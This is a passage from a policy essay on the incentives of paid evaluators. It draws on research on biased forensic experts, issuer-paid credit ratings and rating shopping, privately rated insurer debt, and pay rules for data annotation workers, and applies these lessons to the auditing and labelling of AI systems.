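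The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* points out that not every expert was biased. Those who were seem not to have noticed their bias. When the researchers later sent the participants their scores and asked who was most vulnerable to this bias, people in public service named private practitioners, older experts named younger ones, and newcomers named experienced experts. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* reviews other surveys in which forensic evaluators recommended willpower and introspection as remedies, which are unlikely to help someone who believes the problem lies with their colleagues.

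The experiment does not show how much of the bias came from money. The lawyer hinted to both groups that there might be more work if the consultation went well, so the experts had a reason to please him. They may also have felt that they were on his team. The bias appeared after 15 minutes with a stranger and without a contingent fee. An outside evaluator who spends months with a developer's staff has much more time to adopt their view of the product.

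Experts can also favour a side without changing a score. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarises research on how evaluators prefer to present their results. Those who worked for the defence were more likely to favour five-year reoffending rates and to stress the estimate's uncertainty, while those who worked for the prosecution were more likely to favour ten-year rates and comparisons with high-risk groups. Even if every figure is accurate, a court's impression of the offender's risk will depend on which set it sees. The researchers did not assign evaluators to sides, so some may have held these preferences before anyone hired them.

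The forensic results mean that, in the threshold model, pay can affect the estimated probability of a fault as well as the threshold. Suppose an evaluator flags anything it thinks is more than 50% likely to be faulty. It would put a doubtful chatbot answer at 55% and flag it if it worked for a neutral party, but when working for the developer it gives the answer the benefit of the doubt, puts it at 45% and passes it. A penalty for dishonesty would not apply, because the evaluator has not lied. A back-check could still reveal the error if the second evaluator does not feel the same loyalty.

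### Inspecting a system without a meter

The Gujarat researchers could recognise a false report because the law set a numerical limit and a second team could measure the same chimney with the same kind of instrument. Some AI tests can be checked in the same way. If a developer reports that its chatbot correctly answers 95% of a fixed set of factual questions, a second evaluator can ask it the same questions, probably for less than the cost of visiting a factory. The check might even be more exact, because a factory's emissions change from day to day, while a stored version of a model stays the same even if its answers vary somewhat between runs. But the second evaluator needs to test the version that customers use. Plants in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls that day, and a developer could similarly submit an unusually cautious version for testing.

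Many questions about AI have no such measurement. Evaluators may have to decide whether a chatbot's medical answer is dangerously misleading, or whether a company has done enough to prevent misuse, often without an agreed limit. Their task is closer to judging whether an offender is glib than to sampling wastewater. Bias was stronger on the forensic test that left more to judgement, and Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* suggests that loyalty also has more influence when evidence is poor.

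Unsettled standards also make back-checks less informative. Suppose an evaluator favours its client, and a second evaluator checks 200 of its verdicts on a chatbot's answers. In ten of those verdicts, the first evaluator passed a faulty answer that both would normally have flagged. If honest evaluators always agreed, the back-check would find ten discrepancies, all in the client's favour, and the bias would be obvious. But if honest evaluators disagree about one answer in five, there will be about 40 other disagreements, 20 in each direction. The ten biased verdicts make the split 30 to 20, and chance alone would produce a split at least that favourable to the client about one time in ten. Reducing that probability to about one in a thousand would take around 1,000 back-checks, with a split of 150 to 100.

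Even then, the second evaluator might honestly hold a stricter standard than the first. Having the same people back-check several evaluators would show whether one evaluator was more lenient than the rest. Duflo and colleagues had a similar safeguard, since the same colleges measured pollution under both the old and new rules.

Back-checks of this kind cover only the tests that the evaluator chose to run. An evaluator that wants to please a developer could test a chatbot thoroughly in English, where it does well, and leave out the languages in which it gives dangerous advice. A second evaluator that repeated the English tests would find every figure correct.

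## Credit ratings paid for by the issuer

A credit rating is an agency's opinion, expressed as a letter grade, of how likely a borrower is to repay. Standard & Poor's (S&P) grades run from AAA, the safest, to D, which means default, and plus and minus signs divide most grades into steps called notches. Debt rated BBB− or better counts as investment grade. Investors use ratings to decide what to buy, lenders write them into loan contracts, and regulators base rules on them. US life insurers, for example, must hold more capital against bonds with lower ratings. Under issuer-pays, the borrower pays for its own rating, so most of these users pay the agency nothing. John Moody instead sold the first securities ratings to readers, in a printed volume in 1909 (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, *The Value of Ratings*, 2024). Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974.

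In the market for mortgage securities, credit rating agencies were usually paid only if the issuer accepted the rating. Not all issuer-paid ratings work this way, because an issuer can owe the fee whatever grade it receives.

### Free previews for the banks

To create a mortgage security, an investment bank pools home loans and sells investors a claim on the repayments. Before June 2008, a bank could show a proposed pool to several rating agencies, which reviewed it and discussed its structure with the bank for free. An agency typically earned a fee only if the bank then chose it to provide the final rating. New York's Attorney General, Andrew Cuomo, described this practice at the end of an investigation, according to Mondo Visione's *Attorney General Cuomo Announces Landmark Reform Agreements* (2008). A bank could therefore compare several agencies' assessments and pay for the one it liked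 best.

An official inquiry into the financial crisis found that rating agencies charged $250,000 to $500,000 to rate each collateralised debt obligation (CDO), a product that pools mortgage securities and other debts, according to CBS News' *N.Y. attorney general eyes credit ratings agencies*. Eric Kolchinsky, a former team manager at Moody's, told the inquiry that he had been able to refuse just one particularly questionable deal. The banker went to another agency and still got the two AAA ratings he wanted. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) quotes his testimony.

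On 5 June 2008, S&P, Moody's and Fitch agreed with Cuomo to charge for their reviews whether or not the bank selected them. They would also disclose every deal a bank submitted for initial review, so investors could see when a bank had sought a rating and decided not to use it. The agencies also agreed to examine the banks' own checks on the underlying loans, which they had not previously seen.

In the threshold model, paying for every review removes the extra reward for a pass but not the pressure to win repeat business, because the bank still decides which agencies to approach about its next deal. CBS News also describes the agreements as requiring only partial upfront payments. Suppose an agency whose usual fee is 100 gets 40 for the review and the other 60 only if the bank selects it. With the losses used earlier, its flagging threshold would be 37%, compared with 17% if the whole fee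 were guaranteed and 50% if all of it depended on selection. Disclosure also had a gap, because agencies published their criteria for judging the loans in a pool, so a bank could often predict which agency would be more lenient and never approach the other.

The rating agencies' cooperation agreements covered only securities backed by riskier, non-prime mortgages and ran for 42 months, with the first six months allowed for implementation (Asset Securitization Report, *Rating Agencies Enter Into Cooperation Agreement*). Critics complained at the time that the agencies would still be taking money from the firms they rated (Rhode, *An agency for change*).

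The agreements were the reform closest to a direct cure for acceptance pay, but they were never properly tested. The market had already collapsed, so little is known about their effect. By 2013, when Cuomo's successor began to examine compliance, the agreements had expired. The agencies told him they had not been rating new mortgage securities. The agreements had imposed no financial penalties, and an official told reporters that there seemed to have been little effort to monitor compliance.

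### When S&P changed who paid

S&P began charging issuers in 1974. Moody's had done so four years earlier, so its ratings can serve as a benchmark, which gives a clearer view of the payer's influence. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds. S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's while it still charged investors, but the difference disappeared once it charged issuers.

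The bonds were issued from 1971 to 1978, and S&P's ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category on average. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this cut a bond's yield by roughly a tenth of a percentage point and saved the issuer $51,000 a year. If companies had become safer, Moody's should have raised its ratings too. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

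The higher ratings were not necessarily less accurate, since S&P might previously have been too harsh. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) found that after both agencies adopted issuer-pays, their ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to those of agencies that investors paid. S&P may therefore have raised its ratings because it knew more. A company that pays for its rating may be more willing to share financial information, and an agency with more revenue can afford more analysts. Extra information would matter most for weaker companies, so it could also explain part of the pattern that Jiang and colleagues found across bonds. It does not explain as easily why ratings would rise mainly where fees were high.

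The two findings are compatible because biased ratings can still be more accurate than unbiased ones. Suppose one agency's ratings are right on average, with errors that have a standard deviation of one notch. Another agency's ratings are 0.2 notches too high on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 notches. The mean squared error is 1.00 for the unbiased agency and 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68 for the biased one, so the biased ratings are more accurate. An investor who knew about the bias could subtract it and reduce the error further. Investors who apply a fixed cut-off, such as a fund that may buy anything rated BBB− or better, are the most exposed to the bias.

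Some investors do seem to correct for inflated ratings. Badoer, Demiroglu and James (2019), in *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice*, found that investors demand higher yields on corporate bonds whose issuer-paid rating is more favourable than an investor-paid one. This limits the damage from inflated ratings, but a sound borrower may have to pay more because of its agency's reputation.

### Clients who bring more business

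Since 2010, rating agencies in India have had to disclose which of the companies they rate also buy other services from them, such as consulting on risk management. Baghai and Becker (2018), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, used these disclosures to compare ratings that different agencies gave the same company in the same year. An agency that also sold the company other services rated it about 0.3 notches higher than agencies that did not. The gap grew with the amount the company paid. The median payment was only about 520,000 rupees a year, or roughly $7,600.

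Baghai and Becker found that rating agencies' consulting clients defaulted more often than other companies with the same rating. This makes it unlikely that the agencies rated clients higher because working closely with them had revealed good reasons to. If it had, the clients should have defaulted no more often than the other companies.

Issuers paid every agency in this comparison for its ratings, so the 0.3-notch difference measures the effect of additional business, not of the issuer-pays model as a whole. The estimate may also be low, because the disclosure rule could itself have made agencies more careful. In a subsample of companies with conflicting ratings, where at least one rating was just below a grade that matters to regulators, the gap was about one notch. Baghai and Becker treat that figure with caution because they had to select the companies by their ratings.

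Long relationships seem to have a similar effect. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with a longer history at an agency had better ratings than their observable characteristics warranted, but did not default less. The benefit was larger for companies with more reason to pressure the agency or to manipulate the information they gave it. Pressure and manipulation are hard to separate, but only pressure depends on a flaw in the agency's incentives, because a client that has learned which figures an agency looks at can get a flattering rating even from an analyst who is trying to be strict.

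### Shopping or catering?

Inflated ratings can come from rating shopping among honest agencies or from catering, in which an agency loosens its standard to win or keep a client. Griffin and colleagues looked for evidence of each in 2,790 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007.

A bank sold a CDO in slices called tranches. Investors in the top tranche had first claim on the money coming in, so that tranche could earn an AAA rating even if many of the underlying debts were risky. The agencies used statistical models to estimate how large the AAA tranche could safely be. The bank wanted it to be as large as possible, because investors paid more for AAA debt.

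Banks seldom hid the less favourable rating of a CDO, which is the simplest form of ratings shopping. Of the AAA capital rated by S&P or Moody's, about 85% had ratings from both. If both agencies had kept to their standards, a tranche with two AAA ratings should have been safer than a tranche with one, because it had passed two tests. Investors evidently thought it was, since they accepted yields about four or five basis points lower. Yet the CDOs with both ratings did worse. After allowing for the yield at issue, Griffin and colleagues found that the odds of a formal event of default were 63% lower for CDOs rated by only one of the two agencies.

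This result is suggestive at best, because only 11% of the CDOs were in the single-rating group and banks may have taken their weaker deals to both agencies. Stronger evidence comes from 716 CDOs for which Griffin and colleagues obtained the inputs to both agencies' models. The agencies' estimates of default probability for the same deal differed by 30% on average, but their AAA tranches were typically the same size. The stricter agency had usually moved towards the more lenient one. When Moody's model allowed 10% more AAA debt than S&P's, S&P approved about 7% more than its own model allowed. When S&P's assumptions were more lenient by the same margin, Moody's approved about 3.5% more than its model allowed.

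The CDOs with the largest upward adjustments from the model's results later suffered the most severe downgrades. If analysts had made these adjustments for good reasons, such as a manager's skill that the model ignored, the adjustments should not have predicted trouble. And where S&P had originally thought the underlying debts riskier than Moody's did, S&P later cut its rating further than Moody's did. The agencies appear to have returned to opinions they had held all along.

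Shopping and catering reinforce each other, because an agency has reason to cater only if the client can go elsewhere. Neither was necessarily the main cause of the disaster, though, since a serious modelling error could easily have done more harm than the adjustments made on top of it. Benmelech and Dlugosz, in *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009), think some shopping probably took place but put much of the blame on models that failed to allow for many borrowers defaulting together in a national downturn. They also found that securities rated only by S&P were more likely to be downgraded, which fits shopping better than catering. Griffin and colleagues point out that this earlier work looked at the securities inside the CDOs and that its data ended in January 2008, before many of the downgrades.

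### Loans whose interest depends on the rating

The agencies have argued that inaccurate ratings were confined to complicated products. Herpfer and Maturana tested this in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* using ordinary corporate loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's rating. Disney arranged one such credit line, for $2.25 billion, in 2005. A downgrade from A+ to A would not have changed the interest rate, but a further notch to A− would have cost Disney up to $225,000 a year. An agency that judged only default risk would ignore this difference.

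Herpfer and Maturana followed 1,988 loans to 510 borrowers from 2000 to 2016. In an average quarter, a borrower had a 2.6% chance of a downgrade. When the borrower's cost from a downgrade was one standard deviation higher, that chance was about 0.67 percentage points, or 26%, lower. The effect was stronger for clients likely to bring the agency more revenue, and for ratings that directly determined the interest rate. It was absent in loans that tied the interest rate to accounting ratios instead.

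Borrowers with more to lose from a downgrade also have more reason to hide bad news, which could produce the same pattern without catering. To check, Herpfer and Maturana looked at the fall in commodity prices in 2014 and 2015, when oil and mining companies were visibly in difficulty. Downgrades in these industries were still concentrated among borrowers for whom they cost little.

S&P paid $1.375 billion to settle with the US Department of Justice in February 2015, and Moody's settled for $864 million in January 2017. Unlike Cuomo's agreements, these settlements carried heavy penalties for the inflated ratings of the boom years. Both agencies renewed their commitment to rating quality. Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that the link between the client's costs and the agency's decisions weakened after S&P's settlement or after the 2008 crisis.

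Their data end in December 2016, less than two years after S&P's settlement and before Moody's, so they would not show a slower change. But even a billion-dollar penalty might not alter the rating of an ordinary loan. The penalty followed a spectacular failure that investigators could document from internal emails and models. An agency that waits another six months to downgrade a company can nearly always defend the delay as a matter of judgement, so the penalty hardly changes its expected loss from a false pass.

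The banks that made the loans seem to have understood the problem. They charged more for loans with steeper penalties for a downgrade, and sold those loans sooner. Later buyers apparently demanded less compensation for the risk, although that finding rests on only 75 loans. If it is right, the banks were best able to monitor the rating agencies but had little reason to do so, because they could sell the loans.

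### When the investor wants a high rating

Some economists blame inflated ratings more on rules that rely on ratings than on who pays for them. Herpfer and Maturana cite a model by Opp, Opp and Harris in which such rules can themselves lead agencies to inflate ratings. Cole and Cooley's work, discussed earlier, also supports this view, as does 2026 evidence from a market in which investors often pay for the ratings.

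An agency discloses a private rating only to the issuer or to selected investors. US life insurers held $46 billion of privately rated debt in 2018 and $481 billion in 2025. Insurance regulators accept these ratings when they calculate how much capital an insurer must hold, and in 2021 they made the calculation more sensitive to differences between ratings. *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the basic capital charge on $100 million of bonds used to be $390,000 whether they were rated AAA or A−. The charge is now $160,000 for AAA and $1.02 million for A−. The reform was meant to stop insurers from buying the riskiest bonds within each broad category, but it also made a generous rating more valuable.

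Insurers whose existing bonds faced larger increases in capital charges bought more privately rated debt after the reform. Drexler and Polacek (2026), in *Market Knows Best*, found the same pattern as early as 2018, after regulators had proposed the reform. If insurers had wanted private ratings only to protect confidential information, the reform should not have affected which insurers bought more.

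Several groups have tried to measure how generous the private ratings are. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates the state regulators, compared 109 private ratings with those of its own staff, and The DESK's *Rules & Ratings* gives the results. Li, Oh and Ricciardi, of Columbia Business School, compared later credit losses, and The Royal Gazette describes their study in *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds*.

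| Source of estimate | Comparison | How favourable the private ratings were |
|---|---|---|
| NAIC (later withdrawn) | Private ratings against the NAIC staff's own | 2.74 notches higher |
| Li, Oh and Ricciardi | Credit losses on private and public debt of the same grade | Two to three notches too high |
| Drexler and Polacek | Defaults on private and public debt of the same grade | One notch too high overall, three for investment grade |
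| Gschossmann and colleagues | Bonds of the same issuer in the same quarter | Capital charge 1.9 percentage points lower |

The NAIC withdrew its study after the industry objected. KBRA, an agency that issues many private ratings, pointed out that the sample was 109 of 8,152 securities. The sample was also unusual because every security in it had a staff rating before it got a private one. An insurer has most reason to seek a second rating when it expects a better grade. The result therefore shows how much an insurer might gain by shopping for ratings, not how inflated a typical private rating is.

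KBRA also disputes the Columbia study. Writing for KBRA, Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026) object that the researchers counted accounting write-downs instead of defaults and treated a one-dollar loss like a loss of millions. They add that the strongest results came from debt below investment grade, which makes up only about a tenth of the private ratings. They also say that even on the study's own assumptions, insurers would need about $4 billion more capital, or 0.5% of what they have. KBRA has an interest in the outcome, but its point about the size of the shortfall is fair. Drexler and Polacek's results weaken the other objections, because the two researchers used defaults and found a larger gap among investment-grade bonds.

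The insurers don't seem to be deceived. Drexler and Polacek found that newly purchased bonds with private ratings yielded 126 basis points more than comparable bonds with public ones, partly because they were harder to sell. An insurer that buys such a bond earns a higher return and sets aside less capital than the risk warrants. Policyholders depend on that capital, but they did not choose the rating and usually cannot see it.

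Before 1974, S&P charged investors, most of whom presumably wanted to know which bonds were safe. An insurer under a capital rule may want a high grade for its own sake, so charging the insurer doesn't restore the agency's earlier incentive to rate accurately. Drexler and Polacek treat private ratings as paid for by the investor, though KBRA states that it takes fees from issuers, insurers and underwriters. Rules also don't fully explain agencies' reluctance to downgrade. In the loans Herpfer and Maturana studied, the reason to avoid a downgrade came from private contracts, and the agencies were no more reluctant to downgrade borrowers on the edge of investment grade, where many rules apply.

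### From bonds to AI systems

The estimated bias was only a fraction of a rating notch for ordinary corporate bonds, but the agencies made large adjustments for collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). AI systems are more like CDOs, because honest evaluators can disagree widely about them. An evaluator that wants to please a developer can therefore choose a lenient conclusion without saying anything plainly false.

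A developer could shop for an evaluator the way banks shopped for ratings, by asking several firms for an informal view of its new model and hiring the most encouraging one. Paying each firm for its preliminary work would help, but only if the firms also disclosed that they had done it. Griffin and colleagues recommend that rating agencies report every discretionary departure from their models. An AI auditor could similarly publish its pass mark in advance and explain any exception, which would make it easier to notice if exceptions always favoured the client.

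Evaluators of the most advanced AI models have few potential clients, all of them large. Research that Griffin and colleagues cite found that larger issuers of mortgage securities received more favourable ratings, and that their securities later performed worse. The Indian evidence suggests a further risk for firms that both audit AI systems and advise their developers. Putting auditing and advice in separate departments may not be enough, since the Indian agencies had already separated theirs.

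Credit ratings have an advantage over most judgements about AI because defaults eventually expose bad ratings. A default is public, dated and tied to a particular borrower, but a chatbot's bad medical advice may leave no public record. Even when it does, the developer may already have replaced the model, and people may disagree about whether the advice or the patient was at fault.

Researchers also need a great many ratings to learn much from defaults. In Baghai and Becker's sample, about 1.3% of investment-grade observations preceded a default within a year. A researcher would need roughly 1,800 independent ratings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate at the usual significance level. Rating agencies have graded thousands of companies on nearly the same scale for decades, whereas AI evaluators use many different tests and have published far fewer verdicts.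 AI evaluation will probably have to rely on back-checks, which don't require waiting years for a failure, for much of the evidence that defaults provide in the bond market.

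## Annotation vendors and contract workers

Suppose an AI company orders 1,000 comparisons from an annotation vendor. For each comparison, a worker reads two chatbot answers to the same question, picks the better answer and notes anything false or unsafe. Of the four parties involved (the company, the vendor, a reviewer and the worker), the worker bears most of the risk of going unpaid.

### From the lab to the worker and back

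The AI company's contract is with the vendor. Scale AI's *Main Services Agreement* (2024), a large vendor's public client contract, does little to make the fee depend on acceptance. The client has 60 days from the due date to dispute a charge, but fees already paid are generally non-refundable. Scale sells the labels "as is", makes no promise that they are accurate and leaves the client to check them. But a signed order form overrides these terms, and a company spending millions on labels can presumably negotiate a right to reject labels.

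Scale passes much of its work on training chatbots to contractors on Outlier, a platform it launched in 2023, where payment depends on acceptance. *Is Outlier AI a Scam?* (Martisiute, 2026) reports that Outlier's terms provide for payment only after Outlier has verified that the worker did the task correctly, and offer no clear way to appeal. Under its *Contractor Terms of Use*, HumanSignal, another labelling company, similarly pays once it has verified that the work is accurate and adequate. If the work falls short, HumanSignal can withhold some or all of the payment and close the worker's account.

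Scale AI's *Outlier Updates to Empower Contributors* describes a system of peer review, so the person verifying a contractor's work at Outlier is often another contractor. The reviewer also works for the vendor and can lose their place on the project.

| Arrangement | Who can refuse the work | Who then loses money |
|---|---|---|
| Worker submits a task to a vendor | The vendor, often through a reviewer | The worker |
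| Vendor delivers the batch, standard Scale terms | The client can dispute the fee, but has no promise of accuracy | Mostly the client, if the labels are bad |
| Vendor delivers the batch, negotiated right to reject | The client | The vendor, if it has already paid the workers |
| Worker sells directly to a buyer on Mechanical Turk | The buyer | The worker, and apparently Amazon |

Amazon appears in the last row because it seems to have earned nothing from rejected work. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's technical documentation page *ApproveRejectedAssignment*, a buyer who reversed a rejection had to pay both the worker's reward and Amazon's fee. Amazon therefore had a commercial reason to discourage rejections, and its guidance to buyers did so.

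Less is public about Scale's rivals. Silva lists Mercor among the platforms where people work by the project or task, but this leaves unclear whether rejected work goes unpaid. In *Another AI data annotation company gets sued*, Dzieza reports a class action against Surge AI over employment status and unpaid training and testing, not over pay for accepted work.

Some vendors now sell environments, simulated workplaces where an AI agent practises tasks and a program grades the result. In an example from Epoch AI, a research group, the agent builds a pivot table in a copy of Excel and the grader compares it with a reference solution. A mistake in the reference solution would train the agent to repeat it, so the buyer has good reason to want faults reported. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reported in January 2026 that AI companies were buying copies of websites for about $20,000 each as one-time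 purchases. This shows that vendors charge per item, but not whether the buyer can reject a faulty one without paying for it.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tied payment to quality checks when it ran a bounty for test tasks, which it has since paused. According to METR's *Quality Assurance*, most tasks needed a documented check to be eligible for payment. In the shorter version of the check, another person read the instructions, explored the materials and noted anything confusing or missing. The task's writer still wanted it to pass, but the check meant that someone else looked for faults before payment.

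### The answer most likely to pass

The best data on how often workers lose pay come from Mechanical Turk. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) covers 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers, logged with a browser plug-in. Median earnings were about $2 an hour. Buyers rejected only 0.6% of the tasks with a known outcome, which accounted for 240 of more than 33,000 hours of work.

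Rejection therefore cost workers little directly, but the threat of it could still have influenced them. About 38% of the tasks that Hara and colleagues analysed were open only to workers with a high enough approval rating. The rejection rate would also be low if workers had become good at guessing what buyers wanted.

A worker with 500 approved tasks and 10 rejected ones has an approval rating of 98%. If one buyer rejects a batch of 20, the rating falls to 94.3%, and the worker can no longer take tasks that require 95%. To get back to 95%, the worker needs 70 approvals in a row, all from buyers with lower requirements. Amazon Mechanical Turk told buyers that most workers "zealously guard their approval rating".

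Huynh, Bigham and Eskenazi (2021) describe buyers who rejected whole batches of work when they did not get the results they expected, sometimes because the buyers' own instructions were incomplete. A worker who notices something such a buyer has not anticipated risks having the work rejected.

*Taking a HIT* (McInnis, Cosley and colleagues, 2016) analysed 1,092 comments that 391 American workers made about Mechanical Turk's terms, and found that 437 comments concerned rejection. That proportion overstates how concerned workers were about rejection, because 303 of the 437 came from two threads about rejected work. Workers also described how they avoided rejection. One used a character counter to write 50 characters more than the required minimum. Others looked for short, concrete tasks with obvious standards and avoided buyers they did not know.

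*Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) reports that surveyed workers preferred reliable, reasonable payments to very high but uncertain ones. An unexpected verdict makes payment less certain, so a cautious worker might not flag a problem even if flags earned as much as passes on average. The surveyed workers also reported often lying on demographic questions, perhaps because a truthful answer can disqualify them from a study.

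This evidence shows workers adapting to what buyers will accept, but it does not show them calling a dangerous chatbot answer safe, which is a bigger step than padding an answer by 50 characters.

### Three annotators and one failure

A vendor without a list of correct answers can judge its workers cheaply by comparing them with one another. Suppose three annotators check a chatbot's answer about a painkiller, and each earns $1 only if their verdict matches the majority. The chatbot has given a safe dose for an adult, but the user asked about a child. Two annotators miss this and approve the answer. The third flags it, so the vendor records the third verdict as wrong and pays nothing for it.

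Suppose also that each of the other two would notice a fault of this kind 20% of the time, independently. At least one of them will then agree with the third annotator 36% of the time if the third flags the fault, and 96% of the time if the third passes it. Reporting the fault honestly therefore costs the third annotator an average of 60 cents per dollar of pay. This is the gap between w and f in the threshold model, so even an annotator who is certain of the fault will pass it unless the expected loss from being found out is more than 60 cents per dollar.

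With three annotators, an annotator earns more by flagging a real fault than by passing it only if each of the other two is more than 50% likely to flag it. The rule therefore rewards annotators for flagging obvious faults, which the vendor would have caught anyway, and penalises them for flagging subtle ones.

The vendor also loses information when annotators learn to vote the way they expect the others to vote. If all three annotators report honestly, a majority will flag only about 10% of these subtle faults, but 49% will be flagged by at least one annotator. A vendor that sent every split vote to a specialist could catch nearly half, though it would also have to look into some false alarms. Annotators who try to match each other produce fewer split votes to send. If all three approve everything without reading it, they get paid every time, and the vendor can report perfect agreement to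 its client.

It is unclear how many AI vendors pay this way. A vendor can also use agreement to decide whom to keep on a project without tying each payment to it. The pressure on workers then comes from the threat of losing future work.

### Skipping a broken task

A worker who finds a rule ambiguous or a prompt nonsensical can guess, skip the task or report the problem. On Mechanical Turk, workers earned nothing for a task they accepted and then skipped. Hara and colleagues found that workers returned 12.8% of their tasks unfinished, and that these tasks took up 45,778 of the 143,981 hours logged, or nearly a third.

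Some of those hours were idle rather than wasted on broken tasks, because workers often accepted several tasks at once and the clock ran from acceptance. Half of the returned tasks lasted less than 29 seconds, but the average was over six minutes, so a minority of long ones made up most of the total. The plug-in also did not record why workers returned tasks. Bad instructions are one possible reason, but workers may also have been bored or wanted to avoid a rejection.

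Similar rules apply to some work on chatbots. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews with people working for Outlier and its competitors. When a task at Outlier overran its time limit, workers could abandon it and stop earning, or continue at a lower rate. On some projects, they got nothing if they had not finished by the end of the overtime. A teacher with a PhD described spending two hours reworking a document in which the system had flagged two errors. The teacher fixed one but could not find the other, and faced getting no pay when the time ran out.

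The second error may have been real, or the automated check may have been faulty. Under this rule, a worker who suspects the check is faulty is better off changing the document until the warning disappears than stopping to report the problem. If the worker is right, the client then receives a document that passes a faulty check, and nobody tells the client about the fault.

Lawyers for the workers have made similar allegations in court. Clarkson Law Firm, which represents some of them, describes tasks that paid nothing if the worker exceeded an unrealistic time limit. According to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*, the complaint that led to the settlement accused Scale of docking pay when tasks took longer than it had estimated.

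Reporting a problem takes time too. AlgorithmWatch interviewed a British contractor who started at Outlier on $15 an hour. At that rate, a worker who spends ten unpaid minutes explaining why a prompt is ambiguous loses $2.50, while the explanation mostly benefits the client and the other workers on the project.

Outlier's *Community Guidelines* tell workers to raise concerns through the appropriate channel. They also prohibit making "false or frivolous reports" to support staff, discussing projects outside approved channels, and keeping private records of project material. A company that handles confidential work for competing clients has ordinary reasons for such rules. But a worker who isn't sure that a prompt is broken may wonder whether reporting it would count as frivolous, and a worker whose report goes unanswered has nobody else to tell.

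Some workers may also fear being dropped from a project. Clarkson Law Firm alleges that Scale was more likely to drop workers who voiced concerns about conditions, pay or processes. *High pay, chaotic scheduling* (Bitter, 2026) reports that contractors training AI for Uber and Google complained in 2026 of opaque dismissals. If workers cannot tell why colleagues were dismissed, they may avoid doing anything that draws attention. However, most of the specific complaints concern pay and conditions, so they don't directly show that workers also keep quiet about faults in the AI.

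Some evidence suggests that workers report problems even when nobody pays them to. When McInnis and colleagues launched a Mechanical Turk task with a programming error, 36 workers emailed them within minutes. But a technical error threatens a worker's pay, whereas an ambiguous prompt usually doesn't stop anyone from submitting an answer. The researchers also do not say how many workers encountered the error without reporting it.

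No study described here measured how many defects annotators noticed but did not report. A direct test would give two groups of workers the same defective prompts, pay only one group for justified skips, and compare how many defects each group reported. Without such a test, the claim that workers report fewer defects when skips are unpaid is a plausible inference from the pay rules.

Avoiding unclear tasks could also do harm. If experienced annotators skip ambiguous tasks, the work goes to people who are less likely to recognise the ambiguity or who need the money too badly to be selective.

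### Reviewers with a queue

Reviewers could catch the faults that workers pass over, but they have their own workload. In Encord's labelling software, reviewers cannot skip a task and must either approve or reject it. They can approve it even if it has unresolved issues.

Suppose a reviewer must process 30 tasks an hour, and approving a task takes one minute while rejecting one, with an explanation, takes four. Ten rejections and 20 approvals fill the hour, so if 15 tasks are faulty, the reviewer can meet the quota only by approving at least five of them. There is no direct evidence that quotas have this effect on AI labelling, but research on ratings in online work shows that people are reluctant to give bad marks even without a quota.

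Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), in *Reputation Inflation*, studied a large online labour market where employers rate the freelancers they hire. The average rating rose from 3.74 stars out of five at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of contracts with a perfect score rose from 33% to 85%. Freelancers may have improved, so the researchers compared the scores with the wording of the written reviews. They estimated that more than half of the increase over six years came from lower standards. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

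For ten months, the platform also asked employers for a private score that nobody else would see. Among those who said privately that they would definitely not hire the freelancer again, 28.4% gave a public rating of four stars or more. The platform then began to publish averages of the private scores, in batches so that freelancers could rarely tell who had given which score. The scores started to rise at once, although the written reviews changed little. Filippas and colleagues conclude that employers did not want to damage the freelancers' prospects. Fear of retaliation doesn't explain the rise well, because the scores were still nearly anonymous.

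These employers had paid for the work themselves and gained nothing obvious by praising it. A reviewer at Outlier judges the work of a fellow contractor whose pay may depend on the verdict, and may feel at least as much sympathy as the employers did.

Reviewers can also be too strict. Martisiute notes that Outlier's workers often complain on Glassdoor, an employer-rating site, that their work is reviewed incorrectly. If a vendor removes reviewers for letting errors through but never checks their rejections, reviewers have reason to reject anything unusual. Fewer of the workers' ordinary mistakes would then pass review, but workers would take an even greater risk when they raise an unexpected flag.

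### Between the worker and the client

The 36 workers who reported McInnis and colleagues' broken task could write to the buyer directly. At Outlier, projects have code names, and AlgorithmWatch found that most workers do not know who the client is. A worker's warning about the client's instructions reaches the client only if the vendor passes it on.

The vendor may prefer not to tell the client that a rule is ambiguous, because it may then have to delay the delivery and explain why it missed the problem in earlier batches. A large client can also leave quickly. When Google announced in 2025 that it would cut ties with Scale, it reportedly provided about $150 million of Scale's revenue, or around a fifth, Silva writes. Meta had just agreed to buy 49% of Scale, and Google reportedly wanted to keep its plans and data from a competitor. Label quality was not the stated reason. A month later,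 Scale announced that it would cut 14% of its workforce.

Hiding problems is also risky for the vendor, because the client can relabel a sample of the data, and wrong labels may show up as faults in the trained model. A vendor therefore has little to gain from concealing careless mistakes that the client would probably find. Keeping quiet about an ambiguous rule is safer, because a second team applying the same rule might well give the same doubtful answers. But if the ambiguity is causing the client to reject good work, the vendor has good reason to mention it.

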